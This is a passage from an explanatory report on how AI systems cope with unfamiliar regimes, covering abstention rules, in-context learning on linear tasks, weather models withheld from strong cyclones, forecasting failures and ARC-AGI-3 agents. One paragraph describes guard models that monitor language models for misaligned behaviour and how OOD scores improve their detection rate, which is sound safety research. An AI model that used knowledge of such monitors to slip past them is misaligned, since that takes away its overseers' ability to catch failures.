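| Pendulum | 40% heavier | 99.8% | 2.4% |
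| Crazy Climber | Harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | Harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | Harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| Bipedal walker | Motors at 40% of full torque | 51% | 1.6% |

These experiments used an approximation of SeqRejectron, and simpler rules for combining the policies did about as well in every task except the pendulum. When the walker was instead shoved once at the start of an episode, stopping did not help, because the situations that followed looked like those in training. The method also needs recordings of an expert in the new environment, which may not exist before the system is first used there.

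### Language models

A language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. Whether it should do so depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when c is 1 and 90% when c is 9. When wrong answers lose no points, guessing always does at least as well as abstaining, so tests scored this way favour models that never abstain.

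The rule also needs confidence estimates that stay accurate on unfamiliar questions. Li and colleagues tested BART, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It classified 96% of familiar pairs correctly. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of those pairs also accepted over 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar dataset and over 92% from another, which is about what accepting pairs at random would give. The first dataset has the same task with different sentences, so accepting its pairs may do little harm. The task in the second is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, which BART's three labels are not designed for.

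OOD scores can still be useful alongside a monitor trained to recognise failures. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines guard models, which check language models for misaligned behaviour, with two such scores. The scores are perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is, and the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's features. Adding both increased the detection rate for misaligned cases by an average of 7 percentage points and improved it on all but one dataset.

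## How trained AI systems adapt to regimes missing from their training

Abstaining on an unfamiliar input works only if someone else can handle it. A weather model or an agent in the middle of a task usually has to continue, so it matters whether it can learn a new regime from the data in its input. Many trained systems do this without changing their weights, using earlier examples in their input to predict what comes next. Researchers call this in-context learning.

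A trained system's hypothesis class is the set of rules it can learn to follow from examples. Nobody writes this set down, and the training data alone may not determine it. Suppose that every training sequence comes from a coin with a bias between 0.3 and 0.7, and the system is then given a hundred 1s in a row. The predictor with the lowest possible loss on the training distribution would never give the next 1 a probability above 0.7. But a neural network only approximates that predictor, and it may behave quite differently on sequences that never appeared in training.

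### Linear rules from part of a sphere

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested this with transformers trained on linear regression. Each task is a list w of ten coefficients. An example pairs ten random numbers x with y = w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀, and the transformer has to predict y for a new x from up to 50 examples. The squares of the coefficients add up to 1, so every task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions.

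Goddard and colleagues trained 12 transformers on tasks drawn only from a cap of this sphere, the points within an angle φ of a fixed pole. They trained one for each value of φ from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere) in steps of 15°, then tested each one on tasks from bands 5° wide at different distances from the pole.

When φ was below about 120°, a transformer did well on new tasks from the cap it was trained on and worse on tasks outside it. Above about 120°, it did roughly equally well on all tasks, even those almost opposite the pole. When Goddard and colleagues added noise with a variance of 0.25 to y, this change happened at about 135° instead.

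A Bayesian whose prior matches the training distribution can't do this. Its best estimate of the coefficients is

ŵ = ∫ w p(w) L(w) dw / ∫ p(w) L(w) dw,

where p(w) is the prior density and L(w) is the probability that w gives to the examples so far. Outside the cap p(w) is zero, so tasks there get no weight, whatever the examples. If the true task is outside the cap, the estimate settles on the closest task inside it, as in Berk's theorem. The expected squared error is then 2 − 2cos(θ), where θ is the angle between the two tasks. The table gives this error for a task 175° from the pole. Always predicting 0 would give an error of 1.

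| Half-angle of the cap | Share of all tasks inside it | Bayesian's squared error at 175° |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 0.7% | 3.29 |
| 90° | 50% | 1.83 |
| 120° | 94% | 0.85 |
| 135° | 99% | 0.47 |

The transformers beat this Bayesian predictor on distant tasks at half-angles of about 45° and above, and their error was close to zero above 120°. The Bayesian predictor is the best possible one on the training tasks, so the transformers could succeed elsewhere only because they did not match it.

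The table also shows that a cap of 120° already contains 94% of all tasks, which makes the result look less dramatic. But coverage alone doesn't explain the change, because it still came at about 120° in three dimensions, where the same cap contains only 75% of tasks. The angle was also the same in transformers with two, three and ten layers.

Transformers trained on caps wider than 120° behaved much like ordinary least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error and favors no direction. Those trained on narrower caps did better than least squares on tasks from their own cap when they had few examples, because training had in effect given them a strong bias toward roughly the right coefficients. The same bias hurt their performance on tasks outside the cap.

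Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training tasks from 4 to 2,048. Transformers trained on too few memorised them and failed on new tasks, even inside the cap. For one kind of nonlinear rule, the change came at about 60° or 135°, depending on how the researchers drew the training tasks.

Training data don't fix the hypothesis class by themselves, but the transformers here were extending a familiar kind of task, linear rules, to new directions. Goddard and colleagues cite other experiments in which transformers failed. Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues found that transformers largely fail when the relationship between examples and answers changes, even after training on diverse tasks. Hill, Eyre and Creager found that they fail when the test tasks are at right angles to all the training tasks, for example when an input that never mattered in training becomes the only one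 that does.

### When training already contains the changes

The rule in those experiments stayed the same throughout each prompt. Dudley and colleagues trained transformers on prompts of 30 examples in which the rule changes once, after a random position between 10 and 20. In tests, they fixed the change at position 12. A transformer given no information about when the rule changes closely matched Bayesian averaging over separate regressions, one for each possible change position.

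This is adaptation inside the hypothesis class, although nobody programmed the transformer to look for changes. Its training prompts contained changes of exactly this kind, at these positions, so it was like the learner whose theories include "pattern A until time n, then pattern B". It also learned the range of possible change times from those prompts, and did about as well as a transformer that received the range as an input.

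A change at position 25 would be a harder test, because a Bayesian learner with this prior gives it no probability. Even if the learner assumed the latest change its prior allows, at position 20, it would predict example 30 by fitting one rule to five examples from the old regime and four from the new. A transformer might do better, as Goddard's did outside the cap, but tests with a change at position 12 can't show whether it would.

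Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, study rules that drift a little with every example. They analyse a simplified form of attention that multiplies the influence of old examples by a factor λ at each step, which helps because drift makes old examples misleading. With λ = 0.9, an example 20 steps back counts 12% as much as the latest one, and with λ = 0.99 it counts 82% as much. Training fits the attention weights to the drift in the training prompts. But a rate of forgetting that suits slow drift would be too slow after a sudden jump.

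When a regime shift is planned, people can sometimes tell the model its date, so the model doesn't have to discover the shift. Dudley and colleagues used a pretrained model for tabular data to forecast infectious diseases in Thailand between 1980 and 2021, a period with several changes of health policy. Adding an input that encoded the time to or from the policy change cut the error by about 25% for the forecasts most affected, without any retraining. With or without this input, the model also received a flag for whether the policy was expected to raise or lower cases.

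### Withholding a real regime

A more direct test is to remove a real regime from the training data and then test the model on it. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained versions of the AI weather model FourCastNet on records from 1979 to 2015, with and without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. All versions forecast ordinary weather about equally well, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) discusses this result and points out that the usual random split into training and test data can't reveal such a failure, because both parts may contain equally extreme storms.

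Other versions, trained without strong cyclones in one ocean basin but with them elsewhere, showed some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that basin. Sun and colleagues later found the same contrast in a study of Dubai's record rainfall in 2024. The AI model GraphCast forecast the storm eight days ahead, which they attribute to similar storms in other regions rather than to weaker ones in the same place. The models could forecast a kind of storm in a new place if they had been trained on it elsewhere, but they could not extrapolate from weaker storms to a stronger kind.

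Rarity alone seems to be less of a problem. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluates three recent models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational AI models improved on a leading physics-based forecasting system by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the whole globe. Such models train on records that include severe cyclones, so this result doesn't conflict with the withholding experiment. According to the paper, earlier evaluations found serious shortcomings in AI forecasts of record-breaking weather. Physics-based models have an advantage there because their equations apply to storms stronger than any on record.

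A model can also handle a regime badly even when that regime appears in ordinary data. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three large pretrained forecasting models on road speeds, which switch abruptly between free-flowing and congested traffic. The average error was about 3 mph overall but reached 11 mph during transitions, and intervals meant to contain the true speed 90% of the time contained it as little as 55%. During a transition the speed might stay near 60 mph or drop to 20, and a narrow forecast around 40 would be wrong either way. Sampling from each sensor's past speeds gave better coverage in transitions than any of the models, though it was far less accurate overall.

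It is often hard to know whether a regime was missing from training. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a survey of 401 datasets used to evaluate 22 such models. Only about 6% of the datasets had never appeared in any model's training data, and an overlap of 0.1% could change a model's percentage error by 8 to 29 points. The paper avoids this overlap by simulating new series from known rules. The series are certain to be new, but the rules may not be, because the artificial data used in training often include jumps in level and changes of trend. *TS-Fault* (2026) similarly creates faults in the data at test time, so a model that has memorised the original series still can't reproduce the answer from memory.

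### Games with unknown rules

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tests whether an agent can learn a rule that nobody has described to it. Each environment is a small game on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

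On each level, an agent's score is roughly

(actions a good human player needed / actions the agent needed)²,

and later levels count for more. An agent that completed every level with three times as many actions as the human would therefore score only 11%. The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private, with mechanics deliberately different from those of the public ones.

Scores on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models rose very quickly in 2026. The table compares the standard setup, in which a model keeps only its own notes between moves, with one in which it also keeps its internal reasoning.

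| Month | Model | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The July score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports the 100% in *ARC Prize 2026*. The November scores on the standard setup come from two articles by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

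Models appear to have become much better at learning unfamiliar rules. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. ARC Prize found that it wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play.

Alternatively, training may now cover this kind of game. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could happen. A developer can ask a model to invent similar tasks, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks, which used puzzles about coloured grids. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt didn't mention the benchmark or explain which number stood for which colour, yet the model's reasoning used the benchmark's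 colour code.

Some of the improvement occurred with fixed weights, so it can't have come from training. Part of the models' apparent inability to learn was a failure to retain information. Preserving its reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories. No leading model on the official leaderboard at the time had got past the first level of that game.

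The two explanations are also compatible. Goddard's transformers coped with tasks outside their cap because their training was broad, and a model trained on many invented games might pick up a general method for learning games. That would be a real gain, but the method wouldn't necessarily carry over to a regime that looks nothing like a game. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but says that the key question is how robust its ability is and that outsiders know little about how the system works. A high score on private games shows that a model can learn rules it has not seen, but outsiders can't judge how far those rules are from its training unless the developer discloses what the training contained.

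### What test-time training, tools and search add

Test-time training changes a model's weights while it works on a problem. In the first ARC benchmark, each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A system can make extra examples by rotating or recolouring the grids, train on them briefly, and then answer. This method reached 53.5% on the private puzzles in 2024. The 2020 winner scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, so its hypothesis class contained only the rules those operations could express.

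A system called CompressARC adapts to new puzzles without any prior training. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), it solved 20–34% of the first benchmark's puzzles with only 76,000 parameters. It trains only on the puzzle it is solving and looks for a short description of the grids, much like the learners that trade fit against complexity. Its preference for some theories over others therefore comes from its design.

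Tools extend the class in another way, by letting a model write its theory down as a program. Zeng and colleagues built a harness, meaning the software that surrounds a model and manages its work, which does this for ARC-AGI-3:

1. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects and what properties they have.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes them.
3. The harness compares the program's predictions with everything that has happened in the game so far, and the model revises the program when they disagree.
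4. The model plans its moves by running the program instead of using up actions in the game.

On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% without the harness and 95.4% with it, although in the harness runs a second attempt was allowed at games where the first went badly. The model's weights did not change. This is close to Putnam's queue of hypotheses, except that here the model proposes the hypotheses.

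*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a similar record in files. It tries short sequences of actions, then notes which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, so that it keeps these findings when its input fills up. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 competition, using an open model on a single graphics card with no internet access. Its weights did not change in response to the test games, though one submission used weights Frieder had trained beforehand on recordings of agents at work.

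A model that can write and run any program has, in principle, every computable theory in its hypothesis class. But it can use only the programs it generates, and training strongly influences which ones it generates. The weights then act more like a prior over theories than a list of them. Searching through more programs helps only up to a point, because the model still has to choose among those that fit the data.

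Harnesses can also include their designers' knowledge of particular games. The foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses, but in another game it scored 0% either way.

All these methods need something to check a new theory against. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models work best where their training covers the subject well and they can verify answers exactly. A game responds to every move, so an agent can test a wrong theory within seconds and with little effort. A forecaster facing the first storm of its kind has no records of similar storms and can't rerun this one to test another theory.

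### When a familiar environment changes

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent knows from the start that it has to learn the rules. After a regime shift, it first has to realise that the rules it has been using no longer apply. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, test this with language-model agents that carry out long tasks by typing commands into a computer. Their method has three steps:

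1. Take a task that an agent has completed and identify an assumption on which its success depended, such as where a file is or how a command behaves.
2. Change the environment so that the assumption is false, while keeping the goal the same.
3. Check that the task is still solvable.

Across three sets of tasks, the agents did substantially worse after such changes. They often saw evidence of the change, such as an unexpected error message, but failed to work out its cause and revise their strategy. This failure resembles that of the learner that keeps a false theory because it never considers a rival. It differs from the weather model's failure because an agent that can write programs very likely has a suitable theory available.

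Agents may also fail to collect the evidence they need. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which measures how agents improve over repeated attempts at unfamiliar games, humans tried more varied strategies, while agents more often repeated whatever had worked before. That is efficient while the rules hold, but after a shift it can trap an agent the way staying out of the market traps an investor. The agents also made the opposite error of treating superficial changes as if they mattered. Changing only the layout or the characters, and not the rules, could slow their learning.

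Some newer tests change the rules while the agent is working. The grid puzzle in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) has hidden rules, hazards that may spread, and dynamics that can change partway through. The agent itself can also change, as when an update alters one of its tools, so a failed prediction might be caused by the environment or the agent. An agent that blamed the environment for a faulty tool would misunderstand both.

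*AdaExploreBench* (2026) tests agents in environments whose hidden rules drift over time. The agent must decide when to explore, what to try and how much effort to spend on it. Current agents explored and adapted poorly, even though the rules were much simpler than those of most real environments. The benchmark so far covers only drift within one family of rules, with changes between families left for future work.
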